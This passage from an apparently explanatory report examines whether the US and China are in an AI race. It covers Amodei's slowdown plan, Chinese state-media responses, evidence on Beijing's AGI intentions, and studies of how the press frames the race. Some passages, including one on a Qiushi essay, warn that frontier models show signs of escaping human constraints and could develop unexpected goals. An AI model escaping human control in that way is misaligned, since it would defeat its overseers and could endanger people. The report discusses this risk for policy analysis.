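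However, by Amodei's own figures, his plan would gain little time. In September he wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In November he wrote that American companies were "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If American companies can only slow down by as much as they lead, they can slow down by a year at most, and often by less. To get two years, the United States would have to double its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

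Amodei's slowdown depends on chip controls, which are his main way of gaining time. But they may also make his third step harder, because China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States was openly trying to leave it further behind. The two governments could still agree on narrow dangers that threaten both. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons.

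Shultz accuses Amodei of implying, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Amodei's claim that American companies were "carefully preventing" such risks is also hard to reconcile with his account of the OpenAI incident.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States must keep up with China but thinks Amodei's argument skips several steps. One is how a better model leads to a fleet of drones, which takes minerals, factories and trained crews. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei can reply that he was describing two separate possibilities, in which China either loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it for conquest. But Bauschard is right that Amodei needed to say how large a Chinese lead would have to be, and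 in what, before it threatened American security.

### What Chinese commentators saw

In an article in Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, several Chinese experts argue that Americans who want to slow AI development and those who refuse to share the aim of holding China back. Russia's state news agency republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade said that both groups see AI as the key to whether American hegemony can continue. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

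In its earlier article on Amodei's essay, Global Times counted 12 mentions of China. Xiang Ligang, another technology commentator, said it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested a commercial motive, saying Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had also condemned the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", but this is probably a mistake. According to Global Times, the ministry commented a few days before the essay appeared, in response to the American accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models.

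Global Times has an obvious interest in making American safety concerns look like a cover for containing China. But it had good evidence that Trump and Amodei shared an aim, since both had said openly that they wanted to keep China behind. It had less evidence that the safety concerns were insincere. Amodei had worked on the risks of AI since 2016, long before Chinese models threatened his business.

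Ma's prediction that no company would slow down proved wrong within weeks, when Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Suspicion of Anthropic in China extends beyond state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expected AI to match his skills within a year but kept working on it because, he wrote, other companies would go ahead without him and he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

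### A break with the race idea?

In their autumn dispute, Trump and Amodei mostly accepted the idea of a race with China, but they disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI and how to use an American lead. Trump thought slowing down meant giving the lead away, while Amodei thought companies could use some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024, but now the head of a leading laboratory was asking the industry to act on it.

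| | Keep the lead over China? | Slow down in the United States? | Agreement with China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Yes | No | A channel for incidents, but no joint work |
| Drexel | Yes, and make it as large as possible | No | Unlikely to achieve much |
| Amodei | Yes, and widen it with chip controls | Yes, but by no more than the lead | Yes, on safety, while keeping export controls |
| AI Futures Project | Only if talks fail | Yes, pause AI research | Yes, to slow down together |

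The AI Futures Project came closer to real disagreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

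## Is China running the same race?

China's government wants the country to lead the world in AI, and Chinese companies are competing hard for users abroad. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI before the United States does. Several academics think that Americans who insist China is racing to AGI could help start that race.

### The critics' case

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by the Cambridge University researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), treated the race and the talk about it as separate dangers. In an actual race, developers may neglect safety and governments may drift toward conflict. Talk of a race can encourage the same behavior before a race has begun. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the talk also reflected "real shifts in strategy", including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's goal of global leadership.

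*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) concluded that the race made precautions and cooperation between laboratories less likely, whether it was "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". It also stated that an AI race had long since established itself in practice. These early critics mostly objected to racing, and did not deny that countries and companies were doing it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), rejecting the idea that China was already competing to gain permanent dominance by being the first country to build very advanced AI. He accepted, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point make such dominance possible.

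Rendall and colleagues built on his work in October 2026. They describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could set off a war, or the winner could lose control of what it built. The first two are familiar from the Cold War. The third means a country could win the race and still suffer the worst outcome, along with everyone else.

They give two reasons for doubting that such a race has begun. The secrecy and technology controls around AI are much weaker than those around nuclear weapons in the Cold War, and China isn't openly talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to sell H200 chips to China.

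The comparison with nuclear weapons is a demanding test of whether countries are racing, though, because two countries could race hard without hiding everything. The United States has restricted chip sales since 2022, and its leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share what it learns about controlling AI, even without a treaty. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They reason that no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. That is a good argument for sharing safety methods, provided they don't also help a rival build more capable systems.

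### How believing in a race can start one

The critics' main worry is that the belief could make itself true. That could happen in five steps:

1. American leaders conclude, from ambiguous evidence, that China is racing to AGI.
2. They act on that belief by restricting chip sales, for example, and by declaring that the United States must dominate.
3. Chinese leaders cannot see American motives. They see the United States doing what a country bent on dominating them would do.
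4. They respond by paying for their own chips, guarding their researchers and pressing their laboratories to catch up.
5. Americans take these responses as proof that China was racing all along, and do more of what they did in step 2.

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to make itself safer make the other feel less safe. It can happen even if nobody lies or wants a race.

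The "missile gap" is a well-known precedent. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was deploying nuclear missiles faster than the United States, so they expanded their own program. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* argues that American fears about Chinese AI follow the same logic. The precedent shows that a mistaken belief can drive a build-up, though the Soviet Union really was building missiles that could reach American cities.

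Some of the five steps are easy to find in recent events. Abiri records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Years earlier, PLA researchers had worried about the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American technology controls push a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

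Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that an us-versus-them story wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to join a risky race. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a group of British experts who wrote essays for a Cambridge University project in 2026 thought the idea of a race was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could make itself true.

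It is hard to tell how much of China's behavior is a response to the United States. Beijing was already building up its chip industry when President Obama's science advisers warned about it in 2017. Later export controls cannot have started that effort, though they probably sped it up. Chinese leaders can also see for themselves what AI does. If it becomes as powerful as American companies predict, they will want it whether or not American senators talk about winning a race.

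Governments can also interrupt the cycle. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. Trump's statement was still a marked change from September, when he rejected working with China on AI.

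### What Beijing has asked for

In August 2025 China's State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The council modelled it on its 2015 Internet+ program and wanted AI in as many industries as possible. The initiative's most urgent aims were to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change.

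In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This phrase does not commit the government to a particular method, and it may not mean what an American reader would expect. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a system useful in many fields more than one that matches human minds.

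China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries competed over all three, but none of them had a finish line. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the publication Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now".

The government's handling of computing power points the same way. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so a state determined to reach AGI quickly would have reason to collect them and give them to one or two laboratories. Transformer reports no concerted effort to do so, and considers such pooling necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. China's developers remain numerous. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in the country, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when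 Chinese AI goes rogue?*

All this is consistent with a country that wants AI used throughout its economy, and it is evidence against a state-run race to AGI. But the American government hasn't pooled its companies' chips either, and Biden's 2024 memorandum did not order anyone to build AGI. If the United States is in a race to AGI, the racers are private companies, so a search for Chinese competitors has to include companies too.

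### Chinese companies that want AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. By November 2026, leaders of Chinese laboratories were also talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

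jacquesthibs, who collected these remarks, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". He means that they believe in AI as capable as people but think less about artificial superintelligence. Kyle Chan's phrase for China, "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", now seems to describe the government better than the laboratories.

These statements are the best evidence that China is in the AGI race. But Chinese founders, like their American counterparts, have investors and recruits to impress. They also don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Graham Webster of Stanford University told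 Transformer that AGI in the United States is "a heroic narrative" about one laboratory leading humanity into a new era, and that he finds little of that narrative in China.

### Money and chips

Chinese companies also have far less to spend. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The real gap is probably smaller, because the comparison leaves out public money. Amadori and colleagues cite a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to put 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) into AI. Much of that money could go to factories and robots instead of frontier models.

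The gap in computing power is also large. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch found that China had plenty of electricity but that Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips were less energy-efficient. This comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips at home and rented them abroad. Still, a developer with one of China's largest data centers would have a small fraction of the computing power available to its best-equipped American rival.

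In *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), the Chinese commentator Zhou Li writes that the industry now sees electricity, not chips, as the main limit on expansion. If so, China's abundant electricity would become a bigger advantage, though Epoch's estimate suggests that chips are still the tighter limit for China.

China's spending and computing power show what it can do now, not what it wants to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that putting everything into ever-larger models would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less capital. Spreading AI through the economy suits the country's industry, its data from many sectors and its large supply of mid-level talent. On her account, China's strategy is partly a response to its shortage of chips and capital. With plenty of chips, China might choose differently,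 and supporters of export controls can fairly take that as a reason to keep the controls.

In 2026, Beijing could have eased China's chip shortage by importing more of Nvidia's H200s, but it limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government in a hurry to build AGI would have bought as many as it could. The decision makes more sense if China's leaders care more about independence from American suppliers than about the next year or two of model development. They could still be in a slower race, since leaders who expected AGI in 2035 might make the same choice.

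### Models for the world to download

China's strongest models of 2026 are good evidence for the market race. Their developers published the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. Zhou gives these details:

| Model | Developer | Size in parameters | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Fourth of 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 |
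| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 1.6 trillion | Close to the best closed models on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 743 billion | First on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 |

Zhou says these models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. That gives companies in poorer countries a strong reason to build on Chinese AI. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan feared this outcome when they defined winning as market share.

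Zhou concludes that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. The results partly support that, but they come from particular tests, and American companies have released stronger models since the summer. American agencies also allege that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (which they list as Z.AI) trained their models partly on the output of American ones.

Open weights are some evidence against an AGI race, because a company that expected its next model to bring it global dominance would have good reason not to let rivals study and build on the current one. But a company that is behind can sensibly publish its weights to win users and attract engineers, and it might stop once it was ahead.

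Rendall and colleagues write that only Washington seems to be spreading the story of a race to superintelligence. That may be true of superintelligence, but Chinese writers do describe AI as a competition. Zhou writes of a "model race" and describes the major countries as pouring money into a fierce contest to seize the commanding heights of future development. China's 2017 national plan likewise called for a "first-mover advantage", so Americans did not invent the idea that China wants to lead.

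### Weapons and secrecy

The evidence for a military race is strong. Some of it comes from the PLA's own writings and its open attempts to buy Nvidia's chips. The American armed forces are pursuing much the same uses of AI.

None of this military AI requires AGI. A drone that can find a ship by itself needs a fairly small model, good sensors and a factory. China's work on military AI is therefore weak evidence that it wants superintelligence, although Americans often cite the two together.

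Outsiders know least about any secret programs China may have. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese officials warned leading AI researchers and executives against travelling to the United States. The warnings suggest that Beijing values what these people know. Officials could be protecting an AGI project, but governments also worry that travellers will reveal commercial secrets, be arrested or be recruited by foreign companies.

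A hidden AGI project is possible but would be difficult to run. It would need a large share of China's scarce chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of skilled people whose colleagues would notice their absence. American intelligence agencies reportedly found no sign of the secret project that Sam Altman began warning about in 2017, but that is weak evidence about 2026, when the technology is much more valuable.

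### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. Most of the essay covers familiar problems, including deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the lack of AI in poor countries. But Qing Yuan also warned, much as an American safety researcher might, that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect, and might even threaten human survival.

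According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the passage in an extract, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the editors did not treat it as a mistake. But some readers think the essay may express only the journal's view, and some translate the key term more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

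Similar warnings had already appeared in China. A government safety framework had noted that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers described. In February, the state-run China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

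Americans who favor cooperation with China will read the *Qiushi* essay as a sign of serious concern in an official journal about losing control of AI, which gives the two governments something to discuss. Those who expect an AGI race will notice that the party's theorists now write about an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a short lead could be decisive because of such an explosion, and he predicted that China would compete in earnest once the party recognized the importance of AGI.

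The text fits the first reading better. Qing Yuan did not ask China to reach superintelligence first, and argued that no country could manage these dangers alone. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down either, and fear of AI doesn't always make people cautious. Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both feared losing control of AI and still wanted their side to lead.

The essay also served China's diplomacy. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan accused certain countries of splitting the AI supply chain with export controls and of forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan claimed that these practices had damaged trust between the major powers and held up work on military AI and shared risk assessments, and praised China for helping to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The complaint about export controls is a fair example of the third step in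 the self-fulfilling cycle, although Beijing would want the controls lifted whatever it thought of American motives.

### Does the language of the race rely on racial stereotypes?

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), the scholar Kerry McInerney argues that most critics of the AI arms race have paid too little attention to racism. She first criticizes the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which the West and the East are distinct and opposed cultures. If Americans picture the rivalry this way, she argues, cooperation with China starts to look impossible, because the conflict seems to come from the nature of the two cultures rather than from a dispute their governments could settle.

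McInerney also argues that two older stereotypes return in talk about Chinese AI, and she coined the term "Yellow Techno-Peril" for this. One is the "Yellow Peril", the fear, common in Europe and America from the late nineteenth century, that Asian people would overrun the West. The other is "Techno-Orientalism", the habit of imagining Asians as technically brilliant but cold and machine-like.

The reaction to DeepSeek in early 2025 included some of the language that worries her. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told investment analysts that "we are at war with China". In *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, Povolny (2025) complained that many Americans had turned the race into a battle for human progress that the Chinese had to lose.

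One reply is that Americans have talked this way about rivals who were not Asian. They feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union and treated the Cold War as a struggle between ways of life. China is also a powerful one-party state that censors its citizens and threatens Taiwan, so an American could fear its government without racial prejudice. The NSCAI, which did much to spread the idea of an AI race, also opposed cutting most research ties with China.

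The reply shows that race framing doesn't have to be racist, but McInerney's argument doesn't depend on its always being racist. A speaker with a legitimate worry can still draw on stereotypes, and listeners may then suspect Chinese-American engineers who have nothing to do with the Chinese government. Stereotypes can also lead to bad forecasts. In 2017 some Americans dismissed China as able only to copy, and were unprepared when it did more. But her argument is about how Americans talk, and it can't settle whether China is racing, because a prejudiced person may still be right about what a rival is doing.

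### What nobody outside Beijing can know

Public documents are an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders intend. Officials write plans partly to satisfy rival ministries, as Rogier Creemers observed of the 2017 plan, and may leave out whatever they consider most sensitive. The AI+ Initiative shows what the State Council wanted local officials and companies to do in 2025, but not what Xi privately believes about AGI or what he would do if an American company announced that it had built it.

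China's intentions can also change faster than its plans. AI advanced very quickly in 2026, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least some people in the party have noticed. A decision to race might leave few traces at first. Americans who say that China is certainly racing to AGI and critics who say that it certainly isn't are both more confident than the evidence allows.

Some changes in Chinese policy would strongly suggest a race to AGI, such as the government taking chips from many companies and giving them to one laboratory, buying every foreign chip it could get, or forbidding its best developers to publish their models. In 2026, though, the government was turning away American chips, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were still giving their models away.

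## How have the news media covered it?

Most news articles about AI in the 2010s did not describe it as a race or any other kind of competition, but some headlines did. Wired published "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" in August 2017, and the Wall Street Journal published "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018.

CSET's *Mainframes*, published in 2020, opens with these headlines and examines how well they represented elite opinion. Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for passages that presented AI as a contest between at least two countries, companies or other rivals, which they called the competition frame. The phrases "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent"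 and "AI rivalry" all counted.

The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Imbrie's team concluded that reporting on AI had become more varied. Most of the articles used the frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to argue for change or criticized it. Both kinds of article were more common in Defense One, which prints opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. The Americans who most often used the frame to argue for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon.

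### What counts as a competition

Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) built a program under contract to CSET that finds the frame automatically, and described it in *RheFrameDetect*. To train it, they had an outside company's staff read about 19,000 articles and mark the passages that contained the frame.

In one of their example sentences, the Chinese company iFlytek "often beats Facebook, Alphabet's DeepMind, and IBM's Watson" in speech-processing contests. This counts because it is about AI, names more than one actor, and uses "beats" to put one ahead of the others. A sentence saying that the "US-China trade war" is making China stronger doesn't count because it names two rivals but doesn't mention AI. A sentence about a company "under fire" from the American government doesn't count either, because it describes pressure on the company but no contest for advantage.

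This definition is much wider than race framing. The iFlytek sentence is about companies. The readers also marked a remark that Amazon was far ahead of everybody else in AI, and the word "competition" in a report on a contest between robots.

Two readers working separately agreed on 97 percent of articles and 87 percent of paragraphs. If those figures aren't adjusted for chance agreement, the paragraph figure is poor, because only about 7 percent of paragraphs contained the frame, and two people marking that many at random would also agree about 87 percent of the time. The article counts are therefore more trustworthy than the paragraph counts.

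The program did worse than the readers. Its best-balanced versions found only about a quarter of the articles that people had marked. It did better with paragraphs, finding 87 percent of the right ones, though about a quarter of the paragraphs it flagged were wrong.

### How common was it?

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. They compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 uses, almost as many as the other three combined.

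| Articles | Mentioned AI | Used the competition frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, read by people | 3,496 | 249 | 7.1% |
| Defense One, read by people | 537 | 43 | 8.0% |
| Foreign Affairs, read by people | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Sample from the LexisNexis news database, read by people | 9,984 | 649 | 6.5% |
| Larger LexisNexis collection, searched by keyword | 125,567 | 1,702 | 1.4% |

The keyword search probably missed many articles. It counted an article only if AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry". When Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles by hand, they found six it should have caught. If that sample was typical, the search missed nearly as many articles as it found across the four frames, though the researchers considered six a small number. The collection also left out the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post.

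Even the higher figures are low, partly because much writing about AI consists of financial reports and product announcements. Articles about Chinese AI would surely use the competition frame far more often. None of these studies separates rivalry between the United States and China from rivalry between companies, and articles with the frame mentioned Google more than any other organization.

The 2015 peak came two years before China's national AI plan, which is a good reason not to treat these counts as a history of the race with China. Some of the early talk of an arms race came from people trying to stop one. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, in which they wrote that the key question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting" (quoted in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021). The killer robots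 frame peaked in the same year.

### Studies of more recent coverage

Studies of news coverage since ChatGPT mostly examine how hopeful or fearful journalists are about AI, and contain little about China. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analyzes 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The study used two language models to summarize the moral of each article in a sentence and a few keywords.

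North American articles were more likely than those from other regions to contain morals about risk, greed and bias, and less likely to contain morals about progress, cooperation or competitiveness. This is some evidence that American journalists don't mainly promote a national race. But "competitiveness" can refer to companies as well as countries, and a warning about losing to China might well count as a moral about risk.

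North American news was also more negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33 percent of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of its articles on other subjects. Its AI articles were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere, but the gap fell to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for negative tone.

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, compared 836 articles in English with 826 in Spanish, most of them from 2020 to mid-2024. They used software to group the articles by shared words, then read representative examples. Competition between the United States and China appeared as a theme only in the English articles, while the Spanish ones covered European regulation more. The English articles came from Australia, Britain and Canada as well as the United States, so the result doesn't show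 how common the theme was in American news.

Two studies of leading American newspapers found that coverage had other priorities. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) reports that effects on society and the economy came up most often in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. *Disappointment or hype?* examined three dailies and found a generally cautious tone, which became more positive when the only people discussing a product were those who developed or sold it.

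There seems to be no published content analysis of how American media covered DeepSeek or the 2026 dispute over slowing down. Individual headlines show that some journalists used the idea of a race, but not how many. The question was also raised outside the United States. In July, the European outlet Euronews asked in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) whether China would slow down too "or pull ahead", about six weeks before Dario Amodei's first essay on the subject.

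### How the idea gets into a story

Journalists can spread the idea of a race without believing in it, because what powerful people say is news whether or not it is right. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites two Reuters reports from the week after Amodei's essay. In one, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because of China. In the other, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should answer for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead in the race.

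The views of unnamed officials are harder for readers to judge. The Axios column, which Amadori and colleagues reprint in part, described private conversations with President Biden's advisers. The reporters noted that the advisers also talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but still summed up their view of competition with China as "Nothing else matters, they basically said." Because the column didn't name the advisers, readers couldn't ask them whether that summary was fair.

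Companies supply estimates of who is ahead as well as commentary. In July 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had an interest in how the government saw its lead, had told senior officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Companies also issue press releases. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, accounted for about 30 percent of the competition frames that Imbrie and colleagues counted but about 43 percent of the articles on AI, so press releases were less likely than other articles to use the frame. Companies can also sponsor articles, as Booz Allen did in The Atlantic.

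The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?*, a short digest of commentary from 2025, begins by calling the contest "the space race of the 21st century". It then reports that China files more than 70 percent of the world's AI patents. Patent counts are a poor measure of who has the best models, and American companies had the best ones at the time, but the figure makes China look like the clear leader.

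The Week also quotes a New York Times essay by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who warned that a "China-dominated future is already arriving". It doesn't mention that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups. But it presents the opposite view too, including a RAND researcher's remark that Beijing cares more about concrete problems such as economic growth.

Headlines can make a warning sound more alarming. In June 2025 two experts wrote in Foreign Affairs that the United States should prepare for the possibility of losing the AI race. Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) put this warning in its headline and attributed it to "experts", though the article said American companies still had the upper hand.

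The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* argues that reporters now cover AI as a horse race, as they have long covered elections. Previous research found that horse-race coverage tends to exaggerate the leader's strengths and the weaknesses of whoever is behind. Stories about China often do the reverse and exaggerate its strength, although it is the country catching up. The institute recommends journalism professor Jay Rosen's rule, "Not the odds, but the stakes", which for AI would mean more reporting on safety, jobs and regulation.

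### DeepSeek and the missing Chinese sources

After the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", much of the coverage also treated the model as a geopolitical story, according to an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the magazine that DeepSeek's researchers seemed to see it differently. She said they were discussing technical problems with Americans on X and appeared proud of a scientific result they wanted to share.

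Zhou also explained why American readers seldom hear from Chinese founders. The founders avoid attention, and they fear that English-language reporters will fit whatever they say into a story about the two countries. Foreign outlets struggle to get visas for their journalists, and Chinese citizens usually can't work as foreign correspondents in China, so most reporters cover the industry from abroad. American officials and executives are much easier to reach, so news stories can easily end up relying on their account of what Chinese companies want.

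Some people in China also promoted the idea of a race. Graphika, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, found accounts linked to the Chinese state celebrating R1 as a threat to American dominance. Worried Americans were spreading much the same story for different reasons.

Chinese state media's response to the slowdown dispute reached English-speaking readers quickly. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported the Global Times' charge that his plan was a "Cold War playbook". The essay was mostly about safety, but it had become a story about China on both sides, which Amodei had invited by writing so much about China.

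### Journalists who question the race

Some coverage has criticized the race idea. In July 2025, a day after Trump launched his AI Action Plan, Axios called the race "more a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds" than a conflict whose outcome matters. The article blamed the industry for most of the "beat China" talk and quoted OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had said at an Axios event that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world". But Axios had also published a column by two of its founders, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, that offered a choice between keeping America's advantages and a "world dominated by communist China".

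One prediction in Axios's criticism has held up badly. The article said that differences of language and culture would stop America and its allies from simply switching to Chinese AI. A year later, the former White House official R. David Edelman said on a Brookings podcast that some American companies were uneasy about Chinese models but used them anyway, because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. That makes the market race look more real than Axios suggested.

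The Brookings host, Ryan Hass, played recordings of Bessent and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, talking about the contest, then asked his two guests whether "race" was the right word. Both said it was too simple. But Edelman also saw political and economic pressure in China to compete, and thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic" there than in the United States. Critics who present the race as a purely American invention tend to leave this out.

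In 2026, Transformer traced the idea of an AI race with China through company statements, lobbying and political appointments, which makes its account easier to check than a general complaint about hype.

### Did the press lead or follow?

The dates suggest that the press mostly took up the idea of a race after others had. Robert Work was planning for a technological contest with China in 2014. Wired's "arms race" headline appeared 19 days after China published its national AI plan in July 2017. Bloomberg's "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race" came in November 2018, three months after Congress created the NSCAI. The later idea of a race to AGI reached Washington largely through Leopold Aschenbrenner's self-published essays, think tanks and a congressional commission.

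Journalists made the idea more dramatic and spread it further. Defense One, for example, turned Schmidt's summary of China's goals into a prediction that China would overtake the United States around 2025.

Imbrie and colleagues suggest that specialist foreign policy outlets may have adopted the competition frame between 2012 and 2015 and passed it on to general news. Their evidence is thin. They describe the outlets in their first study as specialist, but about 85 percent of the articles apparently came from Reuters, a general news agency. Only one of the 55 Foreign Affairs articles used the frame. In their larger collection, which included many general outlets, the frame's share also peaked in 2015, so general news didn't clearly lag.

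News coverage could also have influenced officials. A senator who saw a headline about losing to China might have called a hearing that produced more headlines. Events such as R1's release also prompted journalists, investors and politicians to react within days of one another. Separating these effects would require dated counts of how often news stories and officials' speeches framed AI as a race. The existing studies counted only news stories, and there are no comparable counts after 2020.

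## What does the American public think?

Most Americans want the United States to be ahead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between speed and safety, most choose safety. Fewer than half call competing with China a very important goal for AI policy. The numbers depend heavily on how pollsters word the questions.

### Do Americans want the United States to lead?

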